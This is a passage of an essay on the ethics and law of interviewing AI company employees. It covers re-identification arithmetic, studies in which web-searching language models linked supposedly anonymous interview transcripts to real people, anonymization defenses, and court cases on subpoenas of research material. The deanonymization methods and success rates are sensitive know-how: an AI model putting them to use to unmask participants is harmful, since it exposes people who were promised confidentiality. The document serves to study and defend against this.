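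Better pseudonyms might not have helped Ellis. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes also disguised the people in her 1979 book about an Irish village, and later concluded that the villagers could easily decode such disguises. In a rural American town, residents penciled the real names next to the pseudonyms in the library's copy of an anthropologist's book, and a visitor found them 15 years later.

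The sociologist Karen Kaiser faced a different problem, described in Relias Media's *Avoid 'deductive' disclosures by revamping informed consent*. She had recruited women treated for breast cancer through a small cancer center and promised its director that she would present her findings to the doctors and nurses. One participant, whom Kaiser calls Rachel, said she avoided the center's support group because she was a lesbian and didn't feel she fit in. The staff could have used this to improve their services. But they knew Rachel's orientation, and she may have been the only openly lesbian patient there, so they would probably have recognized her under any name. Kaiser had also promised in the consent form to disguise Rachel's identity. She couldn't find a way to do that and still make the point, so she left the information out.

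Rachel's doctors and nurses knew her personally but weren't participants, so the risk that they would recognize her was a threat to external confidentiality under Tolich's definition. Similarly, staff at AI companies often have most to fear from a manager who never spoke to the researcher but knows the team and reads the paper.

### How few details it takes

Suppose a lab employs 2,000 people and a paper quotes a woman on its model evaluation team who joined before 2023. If 2% of employees work on that team, 40 people remain. If a quarter of them joined before 2023, ten remain. If 30% of those are women, the description fits three people. One more detail, such as a doctorate in physics, could easily narrow that to one person.

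The calculation multiplies the population by the share of people who have each trait:

expected matches = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

2,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 3

Using company-wide shares in this formula assumes that the traits are independent, meaning that people with one trait are no more or less likely to have the others. At a real company this is often false. Women might make up 30% of the lab but only one of the team's ten early hires, in which case the description already identifies her. A safer calculation uses each trait's share among people who fit all the previous details, such as the share of women among the team's early hires. An outside researcher rarely knows these shares, but colleagues may be able to count the people from memory.

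The result can also fall below one. Since the participant fits, a result of 0.1 means there is only about a 10% chance that anyone else in the company does too.

A stranger trying to identify a participant has to consider all 2,000 employees, but a teammate only has to consider 40. Some relevant teams are much smaller, such as the nine-person societal impacts team at Anthropic. Referrals narrow the search further, because a participant who suggested a colleague to the researcher has good reason to suspect that the colleague is in the paper.

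Anecdotes are often more revealing than demographic details. Ali and colleagues quoted an intern who had three bosses in three months, and any of those bosses could probably identify the intern. Tolich and Tumilty write that a participant's tone, turn of phrase or well-known opinion can be enough to identify them, and that an outside researcher may not realize this. When a paper labels all of a participant's quotations with the same number, readers can combine the details in them.

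A description that fits three people is still risky, because wrong guesses also do harm. Tolich and Tumilty imagine a survey of the military in which only one of three high-ranking women officers responds. Readers will speculate about all three, including the two who did not respond. Tolich and Tumilty recommend that researchers not report answers from groups this small. At the lab, a manager who narrowed a complaint down to three women might hold it against the wrong one, or against all of them.

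### What language models have changed

Strangers used to need time and some knowledge of the field to identify a participant. AI models that can search the web have made this much easier.

Most of the evidence comes from interviews that an AI tool, Anthropic Interviewer, conducted with 1,250 people about using AI at work, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic published the transcripts in December 2025 after removing some identifying details. These people were users of AI rather than practitioners, but researchers who interview practitioners collect similar transcripts.

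Li (2026) found in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that 24 of the 125 scientists had discussed published work. Widely available models linked six of those 24 interviews to specific publications. Li checked the matches by hand and rejected a seventh that the model had rated just as highly. A match narrows the participant down to the publication's authors, and some of the six matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

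In several cases, the scientist could be identified only by combining answers. The interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details about the project that together pointed to one publication. This is awkward for interview researchers, because asking good follow-up questions is a large part of their job.

Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the release and suggested that it take the transcripts down, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified in the dataset's description that the consent covered raw transcripts, but had done nothing further by January 8, 2026.

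If participants understood that anyone could read their full transcripts, Anthropic has a reasonable defense. But it hasn't published the full consent process, so outsiders can't judge how clearly it explained this. In the 1,000 interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer told participants that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which could easily have given them a different impression. Some of the scientists had criticized collaborators or admitted they lacked confidence in their technical skills, and might have said less if they had expected people to recognize them.

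*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the test to all 1,250 transcripts and found 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. For nearly all of these, a model had to name the same person in at least three of four separate runs. No participant has confirmed a match, so some of the 43 may be wrong, and the method may have missed others.

To measure accuracy properly, Wen and Li needed transcripts whose subjects they knew, so they had a model write 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Human judges did no better than chance at telling a sample of these from real transcripts. Wen and Li then tested 15 configurations of AI models, and the best five correctly named 47.0–48.3% of the subjects. Without web search, three models still named 15–28% from what they had learned in training.

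The difference between 3.4% and 48% comes partly from the choice of people. The synthetic interviews were all based on people with public profiles, many of them journalists, filmmakers or company founders. Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as the risk to people in general. They also used a small model on the real transcripts and accepted only matches that the model repeated.

The risk varied a lot by occupation. On average across configurations, the models' high-confidence answers identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's employer, specialty and publications are online and together often fit only one person, whereas many actors share the same credits. AI researchers who publish presumably face a risk closer to that of professors.

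Masking names gave participants little protection. Wen and Li took 143 transcripts whose subjects at least one system had identified and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organizations. At least one system still identified the subject in 85.3% of them, and someone who wants to identify a participant can try several systems. The average success rate of the 12 systems fell from 75.1% to 62.0%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average to 34.2%. Some models detected the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.

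Wrong guesses were also common. When a model's search results contained the right name but the model didn't choose it, the model named someone else about four-fifths of the time.

These rates don't apply directly to studies of AI companies, which mostly publish short quotations instead of full transcripts and so give a model much less information. But the models in these tests used only public information, while an employer could also give a model its staff directory, calendars and internal messages. Being identified by an employer this way is probably the greater danger for someone who works at a lab.

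Quotations that were safe when a study came out in 2023 may also no longer be safe, because researchers mask a paper once and models keep improving. On the 143 unmasked transcripts, a small model from April 2025 identified 42% of the subjects, and one from July 2026 identified up to 95%.

### Rewriting transcripts to prevent identification

Li, Wen and Li tested defenses on 53 of Anthropic's transcripts in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (first posted in May 2026). This exceeds the 43 verified matches because they also counted interviews traced to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. In their own method, a model looks for details that could identify the person, including unusual ones that a standard list would miss. It then writes several vaguer replacements for those passages and keeps the version that best hides the person, breaking ties in favor of the one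 that loses the least useful content.

They used three models to try to identify the person behind each rewritten transcript. They also measured how much of the content useful for research had survived, by checking whether a reader could still connect participants' backgrounds with what they had said.

| Method | Transcripts still identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with standard software | 26–40 | 95.6% |
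| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| The new method, with its search for unusual details | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The last method has a mathematical privacy guarantee, but at that setting it destroyed everything the researchers wanted to keep. The new method has no such guarantee, and although three models mostly failed to identify people from its output, a better model might succeed.

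Most of the information the new method lost was about who was speaking. Its main versions kept at least 96% of the facts about what participants said and thought. But readers of a study of AI companies also need to know something about the speaker. They would weigh a complaint that managers ignore the safety team differently if it came from a member of that team than if it came from an engineer who had heard rumors.

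Li and colleagues recommend testing material against several models before release. Researchers who interview frontier-lab staff would have to choose those models carefully, since sending a transcript to a lab's model could mean sending it to the participant's employer. They can avoid this by running open-weight models on their own computers. In Li and colleagues' tests, the new method worked about as well with open-weight models as with a commercial one.

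### What each protection costs

Researchers have other ways to protect participants, and most of them take something away from readers.

| Protection | What the researcher does | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized roles | Writes "technical employee" instead of "head of model evaluation" | Whether the speaker was in a position to know |
| Composite characters | Merges several participants into one | Whether one person had all these experiences |
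| Split identities | Gives one participant several pseudonyms | How many people support a finding |
| Withheld transcripts | Publishes only selected quotations | The chance to check what the researcher left out |
| Participants' review | Lets participants correct or cut their quotations | Remarks that participants regret |
| Staged consent | Asks after the interview how to use the material | Details that participants decide to keep private |

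Roles and places are easier to generalize when the researcher knows which details the argument needs. *Anonymising interview data* (Saunders, Kitzinger and Kitzinger, 2015) describes a study of more than 50 people with a relative in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. The families lived all over the United Kingdom, but many had met through the same few clinics, charities and online groups. The researchers changed "Southampton" to "South Eastern English city" because naming the city could have identified a family. They still distinguished England and Wales from the Republic of Ireland, because the law and health policy might differ. Similarly, a study of who can delay an AI launch should report how much authority a speaker had over launches, but it can probably leave out the speaker's gender and year of hiring.

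Do-Ngoc and Carmel made a similar choice in their November 2026 study of AI used against human trafficking. They compared people in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support, so they had to say which kind of work each person did. They kept other details vague, but five of the 14 participants came through referrals, so someone else in the study could guess that those five had taken part. The paper is about how ethical concerns end up in designs, so it also describes some tools' designs in some detail, and colleagues might recognize their own projects. Do-Ngoc and Carmel say only that their masking limits re-identification, and it would be hard to promise much more in a field this small.

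Composite characters can mislead readers about causes. Suppose one employee raised a safety concern, and another, who had never raised one, missed a promotion. If the researcher merges them, readers will see an employee who missed a promotion after raising a concern, and will suspect retaliation. A researcher who uses composites should say so and should never combine events that readers might mistake for cause and effect.

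Saunders and colleagues sometimes gave one person several pseudonyms when their remarks could cause trouble, for example when relatives used rude nicknames for doctors or admitted to smuggling pets into a hospital. A reader who recognized someone from one quotation then couldn't connect that person to the quotations under other pseudonyms. The researchers admit that this could mislead readers. In a study with 14 participants, one unhappy employee with two pseudonyms could look like two employees with the same complaint. Researchers can prevent this by stating how many people made each point.

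Withholding transcripts is the simplest defense against the attacks that Li and others tested, because those attacks use a model to search the transcripts for clues. But colleagues can still recognize a participant from a published quotation, and a court might order the researcher to produce the transcripts.

When participants review a text, they can use their knowledge of what their colleagues would recognize, which researchers lack. Ellis later thought that showing the residents her text before publication might have prevented the trouble. However, participants usually review only their own words. Tolich and Tumilty discuss a researcher who was studying a few institutions in a small country and feared that any informed reader could identify the sites and even individuals. The participants checked their own transcripts, but the researcher couldn't show them the full report without revealing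 what each had said about the others, and some people at different levels of the same institution held conflicting views.

Tolich and Tumilty think this researcher should have asked participants again whether they still wanted to take part once the risks were clearer. Some might have withdrawn, and the study could have lost important material. They believe researchers have to accept this risk.

Kaiser proposed a more detailed version in *An alternative approach to deductive disclosure* (2010). Participants fill in a second form after the interview, when they know what they have said. They can let the researcher use everything, including their real name; use everything except their name, knowing that readers may still identify them; or change or remove the details they specify. They can also set different rules for different audiences, such as allowing a detail in a journal but not in a report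 to their own support group. Kaiser didn't expect many participants to withdraw material, and noted that some studies had found participants willing to share more than researchers assumed. Rachel, whom nobody had asked, might have wanted the staff to hear her reasons.

Letting participants choose between audiences would help less at AI companies. Nurses at a small cancer center probably don't read sociology journals, but AI company staff attend the conferences where researchers publish studies of practitioners. Many of the papers are also free online, so a participant who allows a detail in the paper is in effect allowing their manager to read it.

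Naming one participant can also identify another. Some of the relatives whom Saunders and colleagues interviewed wanted their real names used, partly because they felt that the health system had silenced the patient. The researchers reluctantly avoided this where they could, since it might identify other people. Similarly, if two members of a lab's safety team describe the same argument and one agrees to be named, readers may be able to work out who the other is.

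### Hiding the employer

Hiding the company's name is one of the most effective ways to keep strangers from identifying a participant. If the paper in the earlier example refers to the woman's employer only as "a frontier lab", and there are five such labs, the description fits about 15 people instead of three. But hiding the name does little to stop her teammates from recognizing a story they were part of.

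A study that hides every employer's name can't show which companies behave better, and an unnamed company has little reason to change. Field and colleagues call every frontier lab a "Frontier AI Company", so readers can't tell whether the 11 participants from these labs came from all five or mostly from one or two. Saunders and colleagues cite critics who think anonymization can separate events from the places where they happened and leave the powerful unchallenged.

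Broader categories still allow some comparisons. Ahlawat and colleagues, for example, separated social media companies from companies that sell mainly to other businesses. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so a category such as "lab owned by a large technology company" might fit just one or two.

Researchers can also replace company names with codes such as Lab A and Lab B, which let readers compare companies within a study. But a reader who recognizes one participant from Lab A then knows where all the other Lab A participants work. The codes also don't help readers combine studies, because one study's Lab A may be another's Company 3. If ten studies each included interviews with three people at the same lab, readers couldn't use the codes to group the 30 accounts.

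It would be better for researchers to decide separately for each claim whether to name the lab. Hundreds of employees may know that their lab has a release committee, so naming the lab when describing the committee does not single anyone out, provided the participants agreed to it. But when recounting what one member said at a committee meeting that only six people attended, the researcher should leave out the lab's name, and perhaps the story as well.

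## Whether courts can obtain confidential interviews

Masking hides participants from readers, but a researcher's files often contain recordings, full transcripts and a list that matches names to pseudonyms. In the United States, people involved in a lawsuit can demand these files with a *subpoena*, a legal order to testify or hand over material. Lawyers in a civil case can usually issue one without asking a judge. The researcher can file a *motion to quash*, which asks a judge to cancel the subpoena. A researcher who loses and still refuses to comply is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose fines or jail.

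A *privilege* is a right to withhold evidence. The *researcher's privilege* that some scholars claim is at best *qualified*, meaning a judge can override it if someone else's need for the material is great enough. A *shield law* is a statute that lets journalists refuse to reveal sources or unpublished material.

### Branzburg v. Hayes

Most of the modern law goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972). Branzburg, a Kentucky newspaper reporter, had watched two young people make hashish and promised not to name them. Two other journalists had covered the Black Panthers, a militant Black political party. Grand juries, which investigate crimes and decide whether to bring charges, summoned all three. The journalists argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the press let them keep their sources' confidences. The Court ruled five to four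 that reporters, like anyone else, must answer relevant questions in a good-faith criminal investigation.

The majority opinion cited scholars mainly as a reason to reject a privilege. Academic researchers, pollsters and novelists could all say that they inform the public and rely on confidential sources, so judges who created a privilege would have to decide which of them deserved it. The majority left Congress and the states free to pass shield laws. Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote the majority needed, added that judges should weigh each claim on its facts. Many lower courts have since followed that approach and recognized a qualified privilege, particularly in civil cases.

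Kentucky had a shield law, but it didn't protect Branzburg. The state's courts held that it covered people who had told a reporter something, but not people the reporter had seen committing a crime. Ethnographers learn a lot by watching, so a law like this would protect their field notes less well than an interviewer's transcripts.

### The Netscape interviews

The closest precedent for a study of AI employees is *Cusumano v. Microsoft*, decided in 1998 by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts and nearby states. At the time, the Justice Department and several states were suing Microsoft for using its power over operating systems to push its web browser. Netscape's rival browser had held 80% of the market in January 1997, and Microsoft's main defense was that Netscape had caused its own decline.

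Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard were about to publish a book on Netscape and Microsoft, for which they had interviewed more than 40 current and former Netscape employees. Microsoft got hold of the manuscript and found quotations that suggested mistakes by Netscape's managers. It subpoenaed the professors' notes, recordings, transcripts and correspondence. They handed over some of the correspondence and refused the rest.

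The researchers' promises of confidentiality were rather weak. Their non-disclosure agreement with Netscape covered the company's proprietary information and allowed disclosure under a court order once Netscape had had a chance to object. The interviewees had only a spoken promise that they could check their quotations before publication. A Netscape official sat in on the interviews, and the company's managers saw the planned quotations before the people quoted did.

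The judges still thought this was confidential enough to deserve significant protection. They held that scholars who do research for publication should get protection comparable to that of journalists, since their sources would also stop talking if anyone could subpoena the notes. They then applied a balancing test:

1. The party that wants the material must show that its claim of need and relevance isn't frivolous.
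2. The researcher must explain the reasons for withholding it.
3. The judge weighs the need for the material against the interest in confidentiality and the harm to the flow of information to the public.

Microsoft passed the first step because the case was extremely important to the company and the tapes probably contained more remarks about Netscape's mistakes. But the manuscript named the people it quoted, and Microsoft had obtained it while there was still time to question them under oath. The judges noted that Microsoft, which had eight lawyers working on its appeal brief, could have done so. Executives in competitive industries are already reluctant to talk to scholars, and forced disclosure would make them more reluctant. The judges also gave special weight to the fact that the professors had no part in the lawsuit.

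When Microsoft questioned one Netscape executive whom the professors had interviewed, he couldn't remember making a statement that the book attributed to him. Microsoft could therefore reasonably reply that questioning people a year later is not a perfect substitute for a recording. In response, the trial judge offered to look at the tapes privately if a quotation in the book conflicted with other evidence, so Microsoft could still have obtained a particular passage after losing its demand for everything.

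The appeals judges asked only whether the trial judge had acted within reasonable limits. Another trial judge might have weighed the competing interests differently, and the appeals court might have upheld that decision too.

### The Belfast interviews

Thirteen years later, the same court heard a case about much more dangerous confessions. From 2001 to 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project recorded 41 people about the conflict in Northern Ireland, including 26 associated with the republican side. Many were former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). In 2011, British authorities investigating the 1972 abduction and murder of Jean McConville asked the U.S. Justice Department for help under a treaty. The department subpoenaed the interviews with two former IRA members, Brendan Hughes and Dolours Price, and later any others with information about McConville's death.

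Because Hughes had died, his agreement no longer restricted his tapes, and the college handed them over. It contested the other demands. Ed Moloney, the project's director, and Anthony McIntyre, who had conducted the republican interviews, also sued to stop the subpoenas. The First Circuit rejected their claim in *In re: Request from the United Kingdom* (2012). The judges said that *Branzburg* controlled the case and that a broken promise of confidentiality wasn't enough to block a criminal subpoena.

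The college had more success in the First Circuit's *In re: Request from the United Kingdom* (2013). The trial judge had ordered it to hand over 85 interviews with eight people. The appeals judges read them and found that only 11 were relevant to McConville's death. Only two of the 42 interviews with one person, "Z", were relevant. The trial judge had also ordered the release of an irrelevant interview with "P", which the college had mislabeled as one with "R". The appeals judges refused to act as a "rubber stamp" and rejected the government's argument that courts had no power to review relevance under the treaty.

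| | *Cusumano v. Microsoft* | Belfast Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the interviews? | A company defending a civil case | British authorities, through the Justice Department |
| Why? | To show that a rival had made mistakes | To investigate a murder |
| Could they get the information elsewhere? | Yes, from people named in the manuscript | They didn't have to show that they had tried |
| How did judges decide? | They balanced need against confidentiality | They asked whether each interview was relevant |
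| What did the researchers have to hand over? | Nothing beyond the correspondence they had volunteered | Price's interviews and 11 with other people |

The outcomes differed mainly because Microsoft wanted the tapes in *Cusumano* for its own interests, while the 2012 case involved a criminal investigation, and the public has a strong interest in solving murders. The judges in the 2012 case added that they would have reached the same result under the *Cusumano* test, so a different rule probably wouldn't have helped the researchers. Judge Juan Torruella agreed only reluctantly. He thought the First Amendment gave the researchers some protection, but that the Supreme Court had already decided it was too weak to stop a criminal investigation.

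Civil cases can also go badly for people who protect sources. *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* (Stern, 2026) describes the case of Catherine Herridge, who reported for Fox News in 2017 on an FBI investigation of the scientist Yanping Chen. Chen, who was never charged, sued the government for mishandling information about her and subpoenaed Herridge to learn who had leaked it. Herridge refused, and a judge fined her $800 a day. She had paid $14,400 when a judge suspended the fine in August 2026 and returned the money while she appealed to the Supreme Court. The Court could decide as soon as December whether to hear the case. Stern, who works for a press freedom group, thinks the existing precedent makes it far too easy for civil litigants to expose sources. But Chen has a better argument than Microsoft had, because her case depends on who the source was.

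### A murder case in Canada

Canadian courts recognize no general researcher's privilege either, but a judge there has protected a research interview from the police in a murder case. In 2007, researchers working with the University of Ottawa criminologists Chris Bruckert and Colette Parent on a study of escorts interviewed a man who called himself Jimmy. In 2012, a former research assistant told police that Jimmy was probably Luka Magnotta, whom they suspected of murder. Police got a warrant for the interview, and the professors challenged it.

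In 2014, a Quebec judge ruled for the professors. Canadian judges ask whether the conversation was confidential, whether the relationship required confidentiality, whether society should foster such relationships, and whether disclosure would do more harm than good. The judge found that the interview, which took place five years before the killing, had little bearing on the case. Some of the Belfast interviewers, by contrast, had asked directly about McConville, so the two countries' courts may be closer than their results suggest.

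In 2017, another Quebec court reversed an order that would have made Marie-Ève Maillé give a wind energy company confidential material from her doctoral research. That dispute is closer to what a researcher studying an AI lab might face, though neither ruling binds American judges.

### Journalists' protection in late 2026

The United States still has no federal shield law. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ may make its media policy even worse*, published on December 3, 2026, urges the next Congress to pass one, the PRESS Act. But almost all states recognize some form of reporter's privilege, by statute or through court decisions, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *It's time to pass the PRESS Act*.

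Most shield laws don't mention scholars. California's, which matters because several frontier labs have their headquarters there, protects people connected with newspapers, magazines and other periodicals, news agencies and broadcasters. A sociologist who publishes in journals could argue that the law covers them, but a court might not agree.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court of Appeals says Boston College must release 11 confidential interviews* adds that state shield laws wouldn't apply in federal court. That is right for most cases under federal law, including antitrust suits. But when a federal court hears a civil claim under state law, it generally applies that state's privilege rules. Ritvo, in *1st Circuit*, a guide to the reporter's privilege in that region, cites a case in which federal judges applied New Hampshire's privilege rules. A state shield law could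 therefore matter if customers sued a lab in federal court under a state's consumer protection law.

In federal criminal investigations, journalists depend heavily for protection on Justice Department policy, which the government can rewrite. The department subpoenaed reporters several times in 2026. *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026) reports that it subpoenaed journalists from The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, then withdrew the subpoenas without a public explanation. In January, the FBI had searched the home of another Post journalist and seized her devices.

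In July, the Justice Department subpoenaed New York Times reporters two days after the paper published a story about safety concerns over a new presidential plane. NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) reports that the department dropped the subpoenas after a hearing at which the judge said he believed the government had violated protections for journalists. So far, reporters have gotten some help from judges even without a federal statute.

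On December 1, the department sent the White House a draft of a new policy. It hasn't published the contents, so the Freedom of the Press Foundation's prediction of weaker protection is a guess. The draft's title refers to "members of the news media", so sociologists probably won't benefit from it.

### Delaware's law for scholars

Delaware is an exception. The Delaware Code's *Reporters' Privilege* defines a reporter as any "journalist, scholar, educator, polemicist" or other individual who meets either a livelihood test or an hours test. The person must either have earned their principal livelihood by gathering or preparing information for publication, or have spent at least 20 hours a week on this in each of the previous three weeks or in four of the previous eight. Both tests apply to the time when the person obtained the information, not the time of the subpoena.

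A full-time doctoral researcher would probably qualify. A professor who fits two interviews a week around teaching might not, unless a court accepted that research was the main part of the job. Research assistants are covered if the person they work for is. Scholars who might need this law should record the hours they spend on research.

In a trial, a scholar who qualifies can refuse to testify by swearing that disclosure would break an understanding with the source or substantially hinder work with sources. A judge can still order testimony about what a source said if the public interest in having it outweighs the interest in keeping it confidential, but not if the testimony would make it substantially easier to discover who the source was. The statute sets no such balancing test for grand jury proceedings. A scholar could therefore have stronger protection in a Delaware state criminal investigation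 than in a civil trial, the reverse of the pattern in the First Circuit.

The law also helps researchers who gather material outside formal interviews, because it covers conversations at a "social gathering". But it doesn't count someone as a source if the researcher watched them without communicating, and it excludes researchers who hide what they are doing. An ethnographer who sat silently through a launch meeting might therefore be unable to withhold the attendees' names, though the company would already know who most of them were.

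### Certificates of confidentiality

Some health researchers have much stronger protection. A *certificate of confidentiality*, issued under the federal Public Health Service Act, forbids researchers to disclose in legal proceedings any identifiable, sensitive information about a participant unless the participant consents. It covers civil and criminal cases in federal, state and local courts. Since 2017, the National Institutes of Health has issued certificates automatically for research it funds that collects such information. Researchers with other funding can apply if their work is related to health.

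A study of who can delay an AI launch wouldn't normally qualify for a certificate. A study of burnout among safety staff might, and its participants would probably talk about launches as well. It would be a mistake to add a few questions about stress to a study of corporate decisions just to get a certificate, because the agency could refuse the application and participants might rely on protection that a court later found didn't apply. For researchers who really are studying stress, applying is well worth the paperwork.

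Even for them, the certificate doesn't override laws that require researchers to report things such as child abuse, and it doesn't stop an employer from recognizing a participant in the published paper.

### Subpoenas in AI lawsuits

No court is publicly known to have ruled on an academic's confidential interviews in an AI lawsuit from 2025 or 2026. But OpenAI has demanded outsiders' communications with its former employees. In August 2025, it subpoenaed the nonprofit Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with former employees, students and California legislators.

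The subpoenas came from OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk. Calvin thought OpenAI was using the case to intimidate critics, and said Musk had nothing to do with Encode. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that The Midas Project, another group critical of OpenAI, received a similar demand, which covered its communications with journalists. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. The company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors.

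OpenAI could fairly ask whether the groups had taken Musk's money, but it's hard to see why it would need all their messages with former employees to find out. These groups were campaigners and hadn't promised anyone confidentiality as part of a study. A sociologist would have a stronger claim to privilege, but the demand could easily be the same.

Companies that are parties to a case have to reveal much more. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to give parts of its president's journal to newspapers and authors suing it over copyright. Researchers may eventually learn more about decisions at frontier labs from court records like these than from interviews.

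### If a lab subpoenaed a sociologist

Suppose customers sue a lab for advertising its model as safer than it was. A sociologist in Massachusetts has published a paper in which five unnamed employees of the lab say that managers shortened the safety tests. The sociologist promised them confidentiality in writing. The lab subpoenas the five interview transcripts and the list of names. In a federal case, a judge in Massachusetts would normally decide whether the sociologist had to comply, and would look to *Cusumano*.

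The transcripts are clearly relevant, so the lab would pass the first step. It would then have trouble explaining why it couldn't get the same information elsewhere, because it can question its own employees and read its own test records, whereas Microsoft had to question a rival's employees. The lab doesn't need to know who spoke to the sociologist to find out how long the tests lasted.

The case for confidentiality is also stronger than it was for Cusumano and Yoffie. The participants here are unnamed, the researchers promised them confidentiality in writing, and the employer they criticized is demanding the transcripts. An order to hand over the names would discourage people at every lab from talking to researchers.

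The lab's best argument is that it would be unfair for the customers to use the anonymous quotations against it in court unless it can find out whether the speakers were in a position to know and what the sociologist left out. But the judge may be able to solve this by keeping the quotations out of the trial. Courts generally don't accept a statement made outside court as proof that what it says is true, and the customers can call the lab's staff as witnesses instead.

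A judge would probably reject the demand for all the material but might privately check one or two passages. The judge could also order the sociologist to provide transcripts without names. That would be a poor compromise, because colleagues and AI models can often identify people from the remaining details.

The result could change with a few of the facts:

- If the customers issued the subpoena, they could argue that they had no easy way to find out which employees to question. They could still demand the lab's records and question the safety team, so the sociologist would have a good chance of winning.
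- If one of the five had been fired and was suing the lab, the lab would have a strong claim to that person's transcript. Ritvo describes a 2012 case in which a magistrate judge ordered an author to disclose his communications with students who were suing Duke University, reasoning that people who sue can't hide their own relevant statements. Duke withdrew its subpoenas before another judge could review the order.
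- If the sociologist agreed to testify as an expert for the customers, they would no longer be a stranger to the case and would have to explain what their opinions were based on.
- If prosecutors were investigating the lab for fraud, the Belfast cases would apply, and the sociologist would probably have to hand over anything relevant.

The participants' own non-disclosure agreements create another risk. A private contract can't prevent a court from ordering testimony, and the agreement that Cusumano and Yoffie signed said so. If the lab saw a transcript, it would learn whether the employee had broken an agreement. The judge could forbid the lab to use the transcript outside the case, but managers who read it would still know the employee's name.

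The lab could also sue an unknown employee for revealing trade secrets and subpoena the sociologist to identify them. The sociologist would then be in Herridge's position, because the lab would be missing the speaker's identity. Interviewers can reduce this risk by asking participants at the start not to describe unreleased products or technical secrets. Most studies of how a company makes decisions don't need those details.

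### What researchers can promise

A consent form shouldn't promise that nobody outside the study will ever see an interview. The Belfast Project shows how a form can end up making that promise. Before the project began, the college's librarian told Moloney he couldn't guarantee that the college could resist a court order. Moloney's own contract said that interviewees should have confidentiality "to the extent American law allows". The form the interviewees signed left that phrase out and gave them the final say over any release during their lifetimes.

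Accurate wording would have discouraged people from participating. McIntyre said in an affidavit that neither he nor the people he interviewed would have taken part if they had known about the risk. Employees of AI labs usually have less to fear than former paramilitaries, so more of them would probably still agree. Losing some interviews is better than interviewing people who misunderstand the danger.

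A truthful consent form could say that the researcher won't share the interview voluntarily, will tell the participant about any legal demand if the law allows it, and will ask a judge to block it, but that a court may still order disclosure. The promise to contest a demand depends on someone paying for a lawyer. Boston College, which owned the Belfast tapes, chose not to appeal the order for Price's interviews, and Moloney and McIntyre took up the fight themselves and lost. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should therefore ask their university whether it would defend them, and how far.

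Researchers can best protect confidential interviews by not keeping the material. A researcher can plan to delete each recording once someone has checked the transcript, and to destroy the list of names once participants can no longer withdraw. The ethics committee should approve the schedule, and the consent form should mention it. Deleting the recordings makes the study harder to check, because nobody can compare a quotation with the original, and some funders and journals require researchers to keep their data for years. A court could still order the researcher to testify from memory.

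Once a researcher receives a subpoena, or has good reason to expect one, they must stop deleting records, including those already scheduled for deletion. Destroying evidence at that point can lead to penalties for contempt, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A sociologist who reads that customers are suing a lab, and knows that the transcripts are relevant to the case, should call the university's lawyers before deleting anything.

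## What a small sample can show about a whole company

Suppose a researcher interviews 12 people at a frontier lab, and several say that managers cut safety tests short before a launch. Readers will want to know whether this happened, how common it is, and why. One reliable witness can be enough to establish that it happened. To say how common it is, the researcher needs a large random sample or a complete list of cases, and most interview studies have neither. To say why, the researcher needs to compare cases where the suspected cause was present with cases where it wasn't. A small study can make some of these comparisons if the researcher chooses the cases well.

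### The chance of hearing about something

If a fraction p of a company's staff have had some experience, a randomly chosen employee lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n of them all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one interviewee has had the experience is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of staff with the experience | 7 interviews | 12 interviews | 25 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
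| 1% | 7% | 11% | 22% |
| 5% | 30% | 46% | 72% |
| 10% | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| 25% | 87% | 97% | over 99% |

Even a small study will probably pick up common experiences, but it can easily miss rare ones. This matters most when a paper reports that nobody mentioned a problem. If none of seven randomly chosen employees has had an experience, up to about 35% of the staff could still have had it, at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.35)⁷ is about 0.05. The limit falls to 22% with 12 interviews and 11% with 25.

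The formula also assumes that people who have had the experience will say so. If 10% of staff have had it but only half of them would tell an interviewer, the chance of hearing about it in 25 interviews falls from 93% to 72%, the same as if only 5% had had it and all were willing to talk. Employees who have been punished for objecting to a launch may be especially reluctant to talk.

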